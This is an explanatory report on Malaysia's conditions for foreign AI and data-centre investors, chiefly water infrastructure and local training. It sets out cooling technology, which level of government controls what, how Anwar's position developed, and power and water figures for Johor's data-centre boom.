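# Malaysia's water and training conditions for foreign AI and data-centre investors

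## What does a data centre need, and who in Malaysia can grant or refuse it?

Malaysia's government says it sets firm conditions for foreign companies that invest in artificial intelligence (AI) there. On 25 November 2026, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim named two of them on state television, citing Google: building water-supply infrastructure and training local people in AI skills. An investment condition is anything an investor must do in return for approval, a licence, land, utilities or a tax break. Whoever sets a condition can enforce it only if they can withhold something the investor needs.

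Anwar has been prime minister since November 2022 and finance minister, in charge of fiscal policy, since that December. But land and most rivers belong to the states, not the federal government.

### Power and heat

A data centre is a building full of computers that store data and run software, including AI, for users elsewhere. The very large ones, built by or for companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, are called hyperscale. Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a data centre needs constant cooling as well as constant power. Most of the water it uses is for cooling.

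AI raises both needs because its chips draw so much power in so little space. Servers sit in racks, which are cabinets about the size of a wardrobe. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (Zhang, Masanet and Wang, 2026) cites an estimate of up to 130 kilowatts for a next-generation AI rack, nearly 19 times the 2021 level, and projections of 500 to 600 kilowatts for later racks. Removing heat with air is difficult at that density, so operators of AI racks increasingly pump liquid through metal plates that sit directly on the chips.

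The usual measure of a data centre's size is the megawatt (MW). One megawatt is 1,000 kilowatts, roughly what 400 electric kettles draw at once, and eight of those 130-kilowatt racks would use it up. A thousand megawatts make a gigawatt. Some published figures count only the computers and others the whole site, so they aren't always comparable. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the whole site's power use divided by that of the computers. A PUE of 1.5 means that cooling, lighting and losses use half as much power as the computers do. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the best current liquid-cooled designs could reach 1.07 or 1.08.

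### How cooling trades water against electricity

The names of the cooling methods are confusing because some describe what happens at the racks and others describe what happens outside the building. In *Estimating data center water use*, Masanet (2026) organises them by tracing the path of the heat.

Either air or a liquid carries heat away from the racks. A liquid coolant runs through a sealed circuit of pipes, called a "closed loop". In many data centres, the heat then passes into another sealed circuit, which is kept cold by a chiller, a large refrigeration machine that uses a lot of electricity. Finally, the operator chooses whether to remove the heat from the building by evaporating water or by blowing air.

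A cooling tower cools water by evaporating some of it. Warm water falls as spray through a rising stream of outdoor air, where part of it turns to vapour and carries heat away, and the rest is recirculated. Evaporation leaves minerals behind, so the operator also has to drain some of the water regularly and replace both the drained and the evaporated water. A dry cooler works more like a car radiator. Fans push outdoor air across pipes that hold the hot liquid, and nothing evaporates, but the liquid can never get cooler than the outdoor air. Masanet's rule of thumb is that it comes out about 5 °C warmer.

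The term "closed-loop liquid cooling" is therefore a poor guide to how much water a site needs. Filling the pipes takes very little. Masanet estimates that the chilled-water circuit of a data centre with 100 MW of computers needs a single fill of 468,000 to 1.5 million litres. But the site may still use cooling towers to get rid of the heat. Although Meta's campus in Indiana has a closed-loop, liquid-cooled system, *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) reports that at full size it will need 30.3 million litres a day to remove heat at peak times.

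Malaysia measures water in million litres per day (MLD). Sinar Daily's *Data centres require 876 million litres of water daily* gives average household use as 228 litres per person per day, so one MLD covers about 4,400 people. The water Meta needs at peak in Indiana would cover about 133,000 Malaysians.

Converting megawatts to MLD requires the water usage effectiveness, which is the litres of water used per kilowatt-hour of computing. Zhang and colleagues simulated liquid-cooled racks with evaporative towers, using weather data from 57 cities, and got values from 0.38 to 2.63 litres. For 100 MW of computers running at full load, that is roughly 0.9 to 6.3 MLD. Cool places use the least and hot deserts the most, so hot, humid Malaysia should fall in between. The range is too wide to work out a project's water use from its megawatts alone.

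Using water for evaporative cooling has traditionally lowered a data centre's electricity bill, especially in the hottest hours. Evaporative coolers can use 10 to 35% less electricity than equivalent air-cooled ones in peak summer conditions, according to industry disclosures collected in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026).

That trade-off is easing because newer chips tolerate warmer liquid. Zhang and colleagues find that if liquid can enter the racks at 49 °C, dry coolers can work without chillers for at least 99.5% of the year in every climate zone they modelled. Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips accept water at up to 45 °C. Masanet's rule of thumb allows a rough estimate for lowland Malaysia, where afternoons usually peak in the low or middle thirties. A dry cooler there could supply liquid at about 40 °C more or less all year. It could supply liquid at 30 °C, which Zhang and colleagues treat as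 common industry practice, only when the outside air fell to 25 °C. That happens only on some nights, so chillers would have to run the rest of the time.

A water-free AI data centre in Malaysia looks feasible, but it has drawbacks. Warmer liquid makes the chips draw more power. For Hong Kong, the worked example closest to Malaysia in climate, Zhang and colleagues find that total energy use is lowest at 31 °C for evaporative systems, far below what the newest chips can tolerate. Liquid also does not reach everything in the rack. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* puts the share of heat that still leaves AI racks through air at about 20% or more, and that air has to be colder than the liquid. One large data centre handles this by using dry coolers for its liquid-cooled AI servers and evaporative assistance for the others. Generating the extra electricity can also use water at the power station. Masanet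 puts this at between zero and just under 5 litres per kilowatt-hour for most kinds of plant, though the figure for hydropower is disputed.

### Treated, raw and reclaimed water

Cooling towers can run on water that isn't fit to drink, so the source matters as well as the volume. Raw water is untreated water from a river, lake or reservoir. Treated water has been made fit to drink at a treatment works and reaches customers through the public network. Reclaimed water starts as sewage. Free Malaysia Today's *IWK to push use of reclaimed water at Malaysia's data centres* (2025) describes it as treated effluent that is purified further for uses such as industrial cooling. IWK, the national sewerage company, and Air Selangor, Selangor's water operator, run a reclamation plant at Setia Alam that provides 4 million litres a day (MLD), a small amount compared with what a large site using evaporative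 cooling could use.

A data centre that uses treated water draws on the same supply as nearby households. Using reclaimed water avoids this, but someone has to build the plant and pipes. Taking raw water from a river can still reduce that supply if the river also feeds a treatment works downstream.

### Who decides

Malaysia is a federation, and its constitution divides the power to make laws between the federal parliament and the states. The lists are in the Ninth Schedule, in the English text of Constitute Project's *Malaysia 1957 (rev. 2007)*. Applied to a data centre in Peninsular Malaysia, they and the federal water laws give roughly this picture:

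| What the investor needs | Who can grant or refuse it | Level of government |
|---|---|---|
| Land | State government | State |
| Planning permission | Local council | State, under planning law that both levels can make |
| Raw water | State government | State, for rivers wholly within it |
| Treated water | The local water operator, with SPAN as regulator | Federal regulation, state by state operation |
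| Electricity | TNB | Federal |
| Investment approval and tax incentives | MITI and MIDA | Federal |

SPAN is the National Water Services Commission. TNB is Tenaga Nasional Berhad, the main electricity company in Peninsular Malaysia. MITI is the federal investment and trade ministry, and its agency MIDA promotes investment and handles applications for incentives. Each state has its own elected assembly and a government under a chief minister, called the Menteri Besar in most states.

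Water is the complicated requirement because the states and the federal government both have powers over it. The state list covers "water (including rivers and canals but excluding water supplies and services)", while those supplies and services are on the list that both levels share. A river that crosses a state border is a federal matter unless the states concerned have an agreement about it. *Malaysia water services reform*, by Abdul Wahid, Ahmad and Arshad, similarly says that the states own the resource and both levels of government share responsibility for the service. It adds that the federal water laws of 2006 complicated matters by touching on the states' sovereignty over land and water.

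Those laws gave the federal government more control over water services. Parliament passed the Water Services Industry Act, whose Malay text is the Government of Malaysia's *Akta Industri Perkhidmatan Air 2006* (2006), partly to give the federal government executive power over water supply in the peninsula and in the federal territories of Putrajaya and Labuan. Water operators there need a federal licence. The act as passed also has sections on requiring developers to build water-supply systems and on handing those systems over to a licensed operator, so the idea that developers should provide pipes long predates the AI boom. In the act's provisions on supply, "water" means treated water, and the states still control river water before it reaches the intake.

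SPAN enforces this regime. Under its founding law, the Government of Malaysia's *Suruhanjaya Perkhidmatan Air Negara Act 2006* (2006), it regulates operators, advises a federal minister and must follow that minister's general directions. It has no authority in Sabah and Sarawak, the two states on Borneo, which have kept more control over their water.

SPAN's power over a particular data centre is less clear than its title suggests. A company that wants treated water applies to the state's operator, as data-centre developers did to Air Selangor in Asia News Network's *Tapping sustainable water solutions amid onward march of data centres in Malaysia*. Requests can be refused. SPAN's chairman, Charles Santiago, said that less than 18% of the volume data centres requested in three states for 2024 was approved, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Only 18% of data centres' request for water approved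 last year* (2025). Yet in January 2025 SPAN was still urging the government to regulate how much water heavy industrial users may take, as Free Malaysia Today's *Set regulations on water usage limits for data centres, says SPAN* (2025) reported. On the same day, it called on local councils to make sure that new data centres had plans for alternative supplies (Malay Mail, 2025). These appeals suggest that SPAN does not have full control over the matter. The deputy prime minister, Fadillah Yusof, also describes a limited federal role in EdgeProp's *Malaysia plans specific water tariff for data centres*, saying that water falls under the individual states and that SPAN and other federal agencies coordinate with the operators. He is right about rivers, but his account understates the federal power to license treated water services.

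Councils can stop a project at the planning stage, before it uses any water. Local government is a state matter, so in practice councils answer to the state rather than to Anwar's cabinet. Developers need other permissions besides planning clearance. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia warns that a developer who has planning clearance but has not cleared the environmental impact assessment is still operating unlawfully.

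Electricity and investment are simpler because the constitution puts electricity, the regulation of industrial undertakings and taxes on the federal list. A large grid connection or a tax incentive therefore depends on federal policy. The federal government has used this power to turn investors away. In February 2026 Anwar told parliament that it had halted new applications for data centres unrelated to AI, as Kamel (2026) reported in *PM*.

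The federal and state governments have different money at stake. The constitution gives the states the revenue from land and raw water, while most taxes go to the federal treasury. A state therefore earns something when a data centre buys land or when more river water goes for treatment, and the federal government bears most of the cost of a tax break. Their interests also differ over cooling, because a state short of water has reason to favour dry cooling, which uses more electricity that TNB then has to supply.

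Education, including vocational and technical training, is on the federal list, and so is labour. Anwar's government could therefore tie a tax incentive to a training programme without asking any state. But it would normally need the state government to agree to the use of land and water if it wanted a company to build waterworks on a river.

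## What exactly did Anwar say, and how had his position developed?

Anwar made the claim on the evening of 25 November 2026 on *Dialog Negara* ("National Dialogue"), a programme on TV1, a channel of the state broadcaster RTM. That night's headlines were about his statement that the government would look into a fund to share the gains from AI with Malaysians, and he brought up the conditions in support of that idea. According to *Govt studying wealth fund to share AI gains with people* (2026), an English report by the national news agency, Bernama, carried by Free Malaysia Today, Anwar first backed the fund, then recalled how multinational companies had come to accept the minimum wage, and finally said that Malaysia had imposed firm conditions on foreign AI investors. He named the water and training requirements, and cited Google.

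Anwar's answer on the fund began "I agree in principle", which sounds like a reply to a suggestion that the public should get a share. In that context, the water and training conditions serve as a precedent, because asking foreign technology companies for more is a smaller step if they already have to give something back.

Anwar described the conditions as ones Malaysia had already imposed, not as a new policy. "Malaysia" could mean the federal government, a state government or both.

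The two conditions are also broad. Water-supply infrastructure could be a reservoir, a treatment works or a few kilometres of pipe, and it could serve the public or only the data centre. AI training could be a one-day course or a degree. Google's commitments, a water plant and a set of training pledges, are much more concrete, but they show what one company accepted and are weaker evidence of what every investor has to do.

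### Differences between the reports

Anwar appears to have spoken in Malay, so the English quotations are translations. Bernama's Malay report, in Free Malaysia Today's *Kerajaan kaji tubuh dana kekayaan AI untuk manfaat rakyat* (2026), is probably closer to what he said, because it keeps the loose grammar of speech and adds clarifications in brackets.

The reports differ on how far the fund had got, though all three are consistent with an idea at its very beginning. The English report says the government "is studying" a proposal, while the Malay one says it "akan mengkaji" (will study) it. The Star's *Govt exploring setting up AI wealth fund for Malaysians, says PM Anwar* (2026), published about 50 minutes before Bernama's English report appeared on Free Malaysia Today, is more tentative still, saying that the government would study whether to set one up.

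The other difference between the English and Malay versions affects how to read the word "conditions". In English, Anwar says that the government can "start engaging now, even before legislation is in place". In Malay he is blunter, agreeing in principle and saying he is "not waiting" for the law ("tidak tunggu tentang undang-undang"), without mentioning engaging anyone. He then twice calls the minimum wage a *syarat*, the ordinary Malay word for a condition, and says that multinationals have to comply with it. The English version leaves out the word and refers only to the government setting a minimum wage. Because Anwar used "condition" in the same answer for a law that binds employers generally, his use of it for AI investors does not show whether he meant a law, a term of approval or a point in a negotiation.

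### The proposed fund

Anwar said that he had asked the communications and digital ministries to examine the options, and he cited a proposal by the US senator Bernie Sanders. *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (McNeal, 2026) explains that Sanders's bill of June 2026 would give the American public a 50% stake in the country's largest AI companies. An independent commission would manage the shares and could block company decisions that it judged harmful to Americans. The fund would be worth an estimated $7 trillion, and a first annual dividend of 5% would be about $350 billion, or roughly $1,000 for each person in the country. Sanders argues that the public helped to make the product, because AI "is built on the foundation of human knowledge" (quoted in *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’*, Munis, 2026). Malaysia could not easily copy the plan, because the companies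 that would pay are mostly foreign. It can tax or bargain over what they build in Malaysia, but it has no obvious way to take half the shares of a parent company in California. A Malaysian fund would probably need another source of money, such as a levy, a stake in local projects or ordinary tax revenue.

### The minimum-wage comparison

Anwar used the minimum wage to argue that foreign companies object to a new cost and then live with it. Multinationals had protested that they came to Malaysia because wages were low. He answered that this might have been true 30 years ago, but they now had to accept that living standards had risen. In the Malay version, he also recalls telling them no ("Saya kata tidak").

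Anwar had already raised the subject in September, when he said that the coming budget would address the widening gap between company profits and wages, according to The Star's *Billions in profits, but workers still earning low wages, says PM* (2026). The budget on 9 October included a higher minimum wage, reported in CNA's *Malaysia to raise minimum wages, expand tax relief in spending boost* (2026), and a promise that growth would reach ordinary Malaysians. An election was also approaching. On the evening of the interview, The Star reported him as saying that it would probably be held shortly before or after National Day, 31 August, in 2027. Telling a television audience that foreign companies must give something back also served a domestic political purpose, which is a reason not to read the remark as a careful description of policy.

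The comparison has some merit as an argument about bargaining power. Companies sometimes threaten to leave over costs they later absorb, and a country with something they want can ask for more than it did when it was poorer. Anwar was also right that being foreign does not exempt a company from local rules.

The minimum-wage comparison works less well as a description of the AI conditions. Malaysia's minimum wage is set by orders made under the National Wages Consultative Council Act 2011. The first rate took effect in 2013, and Anwar's government raised the minimum to RM1,700 a month in 2025. The figure is public and applies to both local and foreign employers, and an employer who pays less faces a fine for each worker. A company can look up what it must pay before it decides to invest, but it could not work out its obligations from "build water infrastructure" or "train local people" without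 knowing how much is required, by when, and the penalty for falling short.

The example also fits poorly with Anwar's point about not waiting for legislation, because multinationals complied with the minimum wage because it was the law. A closer parallel to the AI conditions would be a case where the government got a company to pay for something no statute required.

### From what kind of data centre to what it gives back

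Two years earlier, Anwar had been more concerned with which data centres Malaysia should want. At the Ilmuan Malaysia Madani forum in September 2024, he said that a data centre had to involve AI and that offering cheap energy and water was no longer enough. Marketing-Interactive's *Malaysia to focus on AI foreign investments, says PM Anwar* adds that he cited Nvidia's project in Johor, the state next to Singapore, as an example of how technology had to improve to stay relevant. He was expressing a preference for more advanced projects, but it was a loose one because a great many data centres run some AI. He mentioned water only as one of the cheap inputs Malaysia had been offering.

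By November 2024 he was treating water as a problem. At a business summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation group (APEC), he said that Malaysia had "never encountered such a high demand for water" before the data centres came. "I don't know what they do with it", he joked, according to The Edge Malaysia, adding that they kept asking for more water and energy. He said that Malaysia was talking about reassessing its whole policy on water conservation, but the response he described did not include a demand that the companies build anything. Karan Bhatia, Google's vice-president for government affairs and public policy, also spoke in the session.

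On 1 December 2026, Anwar said that Google had decided to invest US$15 billion after nearly two years of discussions with Malaysia, as reported in AsiaOne's *Anwar* (2026). If his account is right, the talks began around the turn of 2024 to 2025. He was already complaining about water in public then but, judging by these speeches, had not yet named waterworks as a condition. The demands he later described took shape while Google was negotiating.

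In February 2026, Anwar reported to parliament a halt on non-AI applications, which turned the preference for AI into a restriction. This is the easiest of his statements to test because it describes a decision to refuse a whole class of applicants, though an official still has to decide how much AI makes a project AI-related. The halt also did not specify what an AI data centre would owe in return for approval.

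Anwar added a training condition on 28 April 2026, when he described high-skilled training as a prerequisite for foreign technology firms. This was broader than his earlier remarks because it covered technology companies in general. Taken literally, "prerequisite" means that a firm without a training plan would not be allowed into Malaysia. "High-skilled" excludes basic computer classes, but it does not specify how many people a firm must train or whether it must hire any of them.

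Anwar did not set conditions for investors in every speech on AI. At an energy conference on 4 June 2026, he said the challenge was to ensure that AI's growth "does not outpace the sustainability ambitions it is also expected to support". He also talked about using AI to run the grid more efficiently and about keeping energy secure and affordable. Xinhua's *Energy transition can be accelerated through AI* (2026) reports the speech at some length and mentions no conditions on investors. At the same event, TNB's chairman, Abdul Razak Abdul Majid, said the company was expanding its grid connections to support the growing number of data centres, with additional government funding.

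So Malaysia was putting public money into the electricity network for these customers a few months before Anwar said it required them to build water infrastructure. The difference makes some sense, because TNB can charge data centres for power for decades, and dependable power is part of what Malaysia offers investors. But extra demand for treated water competes with household demand.

On 4 November 2026, Anwar said at a Google event at Universiti Malaya in Kuala Lumpur that investment came with strict environmental conditions. This was the closest he had come to the water requirement he would name three weeks later, though "environmental" could equally refer to carbon emissions, land or noise. Much of the speech was promotional. Astro Awani's *Pelaburan Google cerminkan keyakinan global terhadap Malaysia* ("Google's investment reflects global confidence in Malaysia") reports that he praised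 high-impact foreign investment for bringing modern infrastructure and jobs and strengthening the country's place in AI.

Anwar took a harsher tone towards the industry in Manila soon afterwards. He said the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) must not let the commercial interests of a handful of technology giants shape the future of AI. His reason, according to The Star's *Anwar warns against tech giants dominating AI development, governance* (2026), was the technology's growing influence on economies and national security. Malaysia's water and training conditions do little to address this concern about who controls AI.

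Anwar's television interview ten days later added less than the headline phrase "firm conditions" might suggest. Training had been a stated prerequisite since April, and he had spoken of strict environmental conditions since the Google event. In the interview, he for the first time paired training with a particular kind of contribution, building for water supply, and cited Google as proof that companies would accept it.

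Within a week, on 1 December, Anwar described the same investment from Google's side. He said Google had chosen Malaysia because it trusted the country's stability and TNB's ability to supply reliable power, and that energy infrastructure had been among its key considerations. The two accounts are compatible, since a government can court a company and still bargain with it. But as the December account shows, Google had also been assessing Malaysia, and could presumably have gone elsewhere.

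On 3 December Anwar returned to skills and asked for more than training in how to use AI. He said Malaysia could not remain a user or imitator of the technology and had to develop its own and train local experts (Hazmi, 2026, *Malaysia cannot just be an AI technology user or imitator says Anwar*). A foreign company can meet a training condition by teaching large numbers of people to use its products, but a requirement to train people who can build rival products is much more demanding.

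## How large is the data-centre boom, and how much power and water does it take?

In the first quarter of 2026, data centres in Peninsular Malaysia drew 1.05 gigawatts (GW) of electricity, more than double the amount a year earlier. TNB had planned to supply those sites with more than four times as much, and many more projects were waiting. Data centres' demand for public water is smaller so far. Johor, which has the largest cluster, has approved about 1% of its treated water for them. Most of the strain on supplies is therefore still to come, and its size depends on how many projects developers finish and which cooling systems they choose.

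### Operating, under construction and planned

Approved investment makes headlines, but it is a poor guide to what has been built. MITI told parliament that 60 projects worth RM368.39 billion (about US$90 billion) had won approval in Peninsular Malaysia between the creation of a federal data-centre task force in 2025 and 1 November 2026. Astro Awani's *Projek pusat data di Semenanjung catat pelaburan diluluskan RM368.39 bilion* reports that only four of the 60 are operating, while 13 are under construction and 43 are still being planned.

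Malaysia has far more than four working data centres, because most of them predate the task force. Free Malaysia Today's *TNB remains resilient, focuses on stable supply and value for rakyat* (2026) reported that TNB supplied 36 in March 2026 and had another 23 projects under construction. Johor alone had 19 in operation by November.

Government totals for investment also differ. In October the Digital Ministry told parliament that 27 projects worth RM225.97 billion had been approved (Alhadjri, 2026, *Johari warns states against overcommitting water for data centres*). That is less than half the number of projects in MITI's list and about three-fifths of the money. The two ministries are probably counting different sets of approvals, so it would be wrong to add the totals or to treat the gap as a month's growth.

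Megawatts are a better measure of the load on the grid, but here too the stages need keeping apart:

| Stage | Peninsular Malaysia | Johor |
|---|---|---|
| Operating | 36 data centres, with planned supply of nearly 4.5 GW (TNB, March 2026) | 19 data centres (state government, November 2026); roughly 0.9 GW (implied by JLL, July 2026) |
| Under construction | 23 projects (TNB, March 2026); 13 of those approved since 2025 (MITI, November 2026) | Part of the 7 GW total below |
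| Planned | 43 of those approved since 2025 (MITI, November 2026) | 7 GW in total if developers finish everything planned or under construction (JLL) |

The property consultancy JLL estimated that Johor's data-centre capacity would grow eightfold to 7,000 MW, according to *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026), a Reuters report on AsiaOne. This implies that Johor already had about 875 MW.

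The 7 GW total for a single Malaysian state is larger than the 6 GW pipeline that the research firm Arizton estimates for all of Southeast Asia, with Malaysia in the lead (Stan, 2026, *Southeast Asia data centre investment to hit $35bn by 2031*). Much of the difference must come from what each firm counts. A developer can announce a campus, buy land and reserve a grid connection years before it has a customer. Some of these projects will shrink or disappear, so the 7 GW is not a reliable forecast.

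### Why the boom came to Malaysia

The boom began when Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, after a decade of construction had strained its land, water and electricity. The pause lasted until 2022. Companies still wanted computers near Singapore, and Johor is just across a narrow strait. The Reuters report values the resulting investment in Johor at US$35 billion and names Amazon, Microsoft, Tencent and Alibaba among the companies that came. Singapore has since resumed approvals, but only for limited capacity.

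Johor also had cheaper land and affordable power. Anwar said Malaysia had turned away applicants that were "merely data centres taking advantage of cheaper water facilities and lower energy prices", as quoted in *Non-AI data centre investments curbed over water, energy concerns* (Amin, 2026). Those low prices were part of the attraction, but Malaysia now worries about running short of both water and energy.

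AI then made the projects larger, because training and running AI models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and the companies that buy them need sites with enough power to run them. US restrictions on selling the most advanced chips to China have also given Chinese companies a reason to rent computing in third countries, including Malaysia. Arizton expects data-centre investment in Southeast Asia to more than double to US$35.08 billion by 2031.

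Malaysia can't count on getting all of this investment. Nicholas Tuan, an analyst at the property firm Savills, told Reuters that closer scrutiny in Malaysia might send some investment elsewhere, and that he was already seeing more interest in Thailand. But he also called Johor "amongst the most stable" locations for infrastructure, government support and resources. If he is right, Johor has some room to ask more of investors, as long as its power and water supplies hold up.

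### Electricity: what TNB has promised and what data centres draw

A data centre rarely uses its full electricity allowance when it opens. The operator reserves enough for the finished site, then installs servers in stages as customers arrive. TNB must prepare to supply the full amount even while actual demand, which the industry calls load utilisation, is well below it.

Demand has been catching up quickly:

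| Period | Data-centre load | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 190 MW | Reported |
| September 2024 | 248 MW | Reported |
| First quarter of 2025 | About 480 MW | Calculated from the later growth rate |
| Mid-2025 | 603 MW | Reported |
| Last quarter of 2025 | About 850 MW | Calculated from the later growth rate |
| First quarter of 2026 | 1,050 MW | Reported |

Data centres' power load more than quadrupled in the 18 months to March 2026. The Star's *Higher power needs from data centres to lift TNB* (2024) gives the 2024 figures, Kamel gives the Energy Commission's figure for mid-2025, and The Star's *TNB demand surges on data centre expansion* (2026) gives the latest figure.

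Even so, the load grew more slowly than TNB had expected. In late 2024 its managers told analysts that data centres would be using 60 to 70% of connected capacity by the end of that year, which meant at least 1 GW of the 1.7 GW connected. The load did not reach 1 GW until early 2026. By then the planned supply for operating sites had risen to nearly 4.5 GW, and they were using about 23% of it. Developers have so far used much less power than they projected, which is a reason to discount the larger figures for the future.

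Liew Chin Tong, the deputy trade minister, gave a higher percentage in parliament, saying that the 603 MW drawn in mid-2025 was nearly half of the demand operators had declared. That implies declared demand of only about 1.3 GW, far below the supply TNB had been planning, so the two percentages are shares of different totals. The declared demand may have been what operators expected to need at that stage.

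Peak demand on the peninsula has been around 20 GW in recent years, so data centres accounted for about 5% of it in early 2026. If they used all of their planned 4.5 GW, they would account for over a fifth of a peak that size. The broader pipeline, which BIMB Research put at 8.3 GW, equals about two-fifths of that peak. Another 16 hyperscale applications were under review at the time.

Data centres already account for a larger share of the growth in electricity demand than of total demand. The Energy Commission's *Suruhanjaya Tenaga Annual Regulatory Review* (2026) lists data centres, economic growth and electrification as causes of the new demand peaks in 2025. TNB projected that demand would grow by 4.5 to 5.5% in 2026, or about 0.9 to 1.1 GW on a 20 GW system. The data-centre load rose by nearly 0.6 GW in the year to March, so data centres could plausibly account for half or more of the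 projected increase.

Forecasts for the 2030s are less reliable. In 2024 Kenanga Research forecast more than 5,000 MW of data-centre demand by 2035, equal to 20% of total generating capacity. That now looks cautious, because the load would pass 5,000 MW in the spring of 2028 if it kept growing at its latest annual rate of 117%. Growth that fast seldom lasts, since each doubling takes twice as much construction as the one before, but it would have to slow sharply for demand not to reach 5,000 MW until 2035.

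The problem is more concentrated in Johor, where the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie thinks data centres could take about 40% of the state's electricity by 2035 (Hsiao, 2026, *Johor's power grid faces mounting strain as data centre pipeline expands*). Spare power stations elsewhere on the peninsula would help only if TNB could deliver their output through the lines and substations that serve Johor.

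The government says there is enough electricity for now. In February Anwar cited projections by the energy and water ministry that capacity would be adequate for one to two years, based on current applications. *Bekalan tenaga negara stabil di sebalik lonjakan pusat data* (Zulkifli, 2026) reported that the assurance given at the end of November covered the next two years. Both assurances are believable, because data centres were using only 5% of the peak and even another year of doubling would add little more than 1 GW.

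Two years is a short time for this industry, because a data centre draws power for decades and large power stations and transmission lines commonly take more than two years to build. The November assurance runs out in late 2028. If growth continued at its latest rate, the planned 4.5 GW would be fully in use before then. For the years after 2028, Anwar pointed to a regional grid, with lines from Vietnam and hydropower from Sarawak. Those plans would also supply Singapore, so Malaysia could not count on all of the power.

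Some of the largest developers may generate their own power on site. The operator DayOne and TNB's generation subsidiary are exploring up to 1.5 GW of dedicated generation, possibly with batteries, at a planned site in Selangor, according to Telecompaper's *DayOne and TNB explore 1.5 GW on-site power supply*. The agreement so far commits them only to study the idea. If built, the site could have more generating capacity than all the data centres on TNB's network were using in March. On-site generation would relieve the grid, but it would still need a fuel supply.

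### How much water would a 100 MW site use?

A 100 MW site is a reasonable example for Malaysia, where TNB's planned supply averages about 125 MW for each of its 36 operating customers. If the site runs 100 MW of computers at full load, they use 2.4 million kilowatt-hours a day (100,000 kilowatts × 24 hours). Multiplying that by the litres of water used per kilowatt-hour gives the daily water demand.

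The closest figure to a local rate of water use comes from Malaysia's central bank, which Reuters cites as saying that a 50 MW data centre can use as much water as 2,200 households. At that rate, a 100 MW site could use as much as 4,400 households. With about 3.8 people per household and 228 litres per person a day, a household uses roughly 870 litres a day, so the site could use up to 3.8 MLD. That is about 1.6 litres per kilowatt-hour, near the middle of Zhang and colleagues' range for evaporative cooling.

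| Cooling and assumed rate | Litres per kWh | MLD | Equivalent households |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry coolers, no evaporation | Close to 0 | Close to 0 | Very few |
| Evaporative, lowest simulated rate | 0.38 | 0.9 | 1,050 |
| Central bank's comparison | 1.6 | 3.8 | 4,400 |
| Evaporative, highest simulated rate | 2.63 | 6.3 | 7,300 |

Neither simulated extreme is a good prediction for Johor's climate, and the central bank's comparison is rough too. The bank also equates the electricity use of a 50 MW site with that of 22,000 households. If the site ran at full capacity, each household would use about 1,600 kilowatt-hours a month, well above what most Malaysian homes consume. The bank may have assumed a site running below capacity, which would put water use above 1.6 litres per kilowatt-hour, or it may have used different assumptions for the two comparisons. I would treat 3.8 MLD as correct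 only to an order of magnitude.

Dry cooling also needs extra electricity. Each 0.1 it adds to a site's power usage effectiveness means another 10 MW for every 100 MW of computers. Across 7 GW of computers in Johor, an increase of 0.1 would add 700 MW, or two-thirds of what all the data centres on TNB's network drew in early 2026.

### What Johor's data centres asked for and what they got

Johor's 19 operating data centres applied for 73.088 million litres of treated water a day, and the state approved 21.277 million, or 29%. Mohamad Fazli Mohamad Salleh, the state executive councillor for works and infrastructure, gave these figures to the Johor assembly on 20 November 2026. Free Malaysia Today's *Only 21mil litres per day of treated water approved for data centres* (2026) reports that the chief minister, Onn Hafiz Ghazi, repeated them a week later and denied that data centres would disrupt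 supply. EconoTimes' *Johor Says Data Centers Use 1.05% of Treated Water Output* (2026) has the fullest account of the figures.

The volume approved for data centres is 1.05% of Johor's average treated-water output of 2,034 MLD. Households use 904 MLD and industry 635 MLD. The remaining 495 MLD, almost a quarter of the total, presumably includes a lot of leakage and unbilled water, in which case Johor loses many times more treated water than it has approved for data centres.

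News outlets disagree about what the 1.05% measures. The Star's *Data centres use just over 1% of Johor's treated water output* (2026) describes it as usage, whereas Berita Harian's *Johor hadkan bekalan air pusat data pada 1.05 peratus* (2026) calls it the approved supply. It is probably the approved supply, because Fazli compared it with the volume applied for. If so, actual consumption could be lower, particularly at sites still filling up with servers.

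The 21 MLD figure also covers only treated water. Berita Harian reports that the state has told operators who need more for cooling to use an alternative source, Johor Special Water. The Chinese operator ZDATA told Reuters that its Johor data centre runs entirely on treated wastewater. The industry may therefore use more water in total than its share of treated water suggests.

On average, each of the 19 sites asked for 3.8 million litres of water a day and received approval for 1.1 million. The cut may have affected operators less than it seems. If Johor's operating capacity is about 875 MW, the applications came to roughly 3.5 litres per kilowatt-hour at full load, more than Zhang and colleagues found even in hot deserts. Operators may have asked for a generous margin, or for the needs of later phases. The approved volume comes to about 1 litre per kilowatt-hour, which might be enough for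 an efficient evaporative system.

The 1.05% share is low because little of the planned capacity is running, so it doesn't show that the full pipeline would be harmless. At the central bank's rate of water use, 7 GW of computers at full load would need about 267 MLD, or 13% of Johor's present output. The simulated extremes are 64 and 442 MLD, or 3% and 22% of output. Demand for treated water would be lower if developers dropped projects, ran below full load, used reclaimed water or chose dry cooling.

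The largest national figure is more doubtful. Kamel repeats a projection attributed to SPAN that data centres would need around 876 MLD by 2025, enough for nearly four million people. In November 2026, however, the largest cluster in the country had approval for only 21 MLD. Even at the highest simulated rate of water use, 876 MLD would cool almost 14 GW of computers at full load, while the recorded load was about 1 GW. The projection looks more like the total developers requested than an estimate of what they would use.

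### Dry reservoirs, protests and official assurances

Johor published its figures during a drought. Water levels had fallen at six dams, and Fazli was answering claims that data centres were to blame. He attributed the decline to prolonged dry weather and El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that often brings drought to the region. Forecasters expected El Niño to peak in March 2027. Fazli also said the 19 data centres did not depend on those dams. They get their water from the Semangar and Sungai Johor treatment plants, which draw on the Johor River.

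This answers the accusation about the dams well, but it is less useful for judging whether Johor has water to spare. The Johor River supplies households and Singapore as well as data centres, and dry weather lowers rivers too. A new connection depends on the margin between what those two plants can produce in a dry month and what their existing customers need. A percentage of average state-wide output does not measure that margin, and a plant near its limit could struggle to supply even a customer that uses a tiny share of the state's water.

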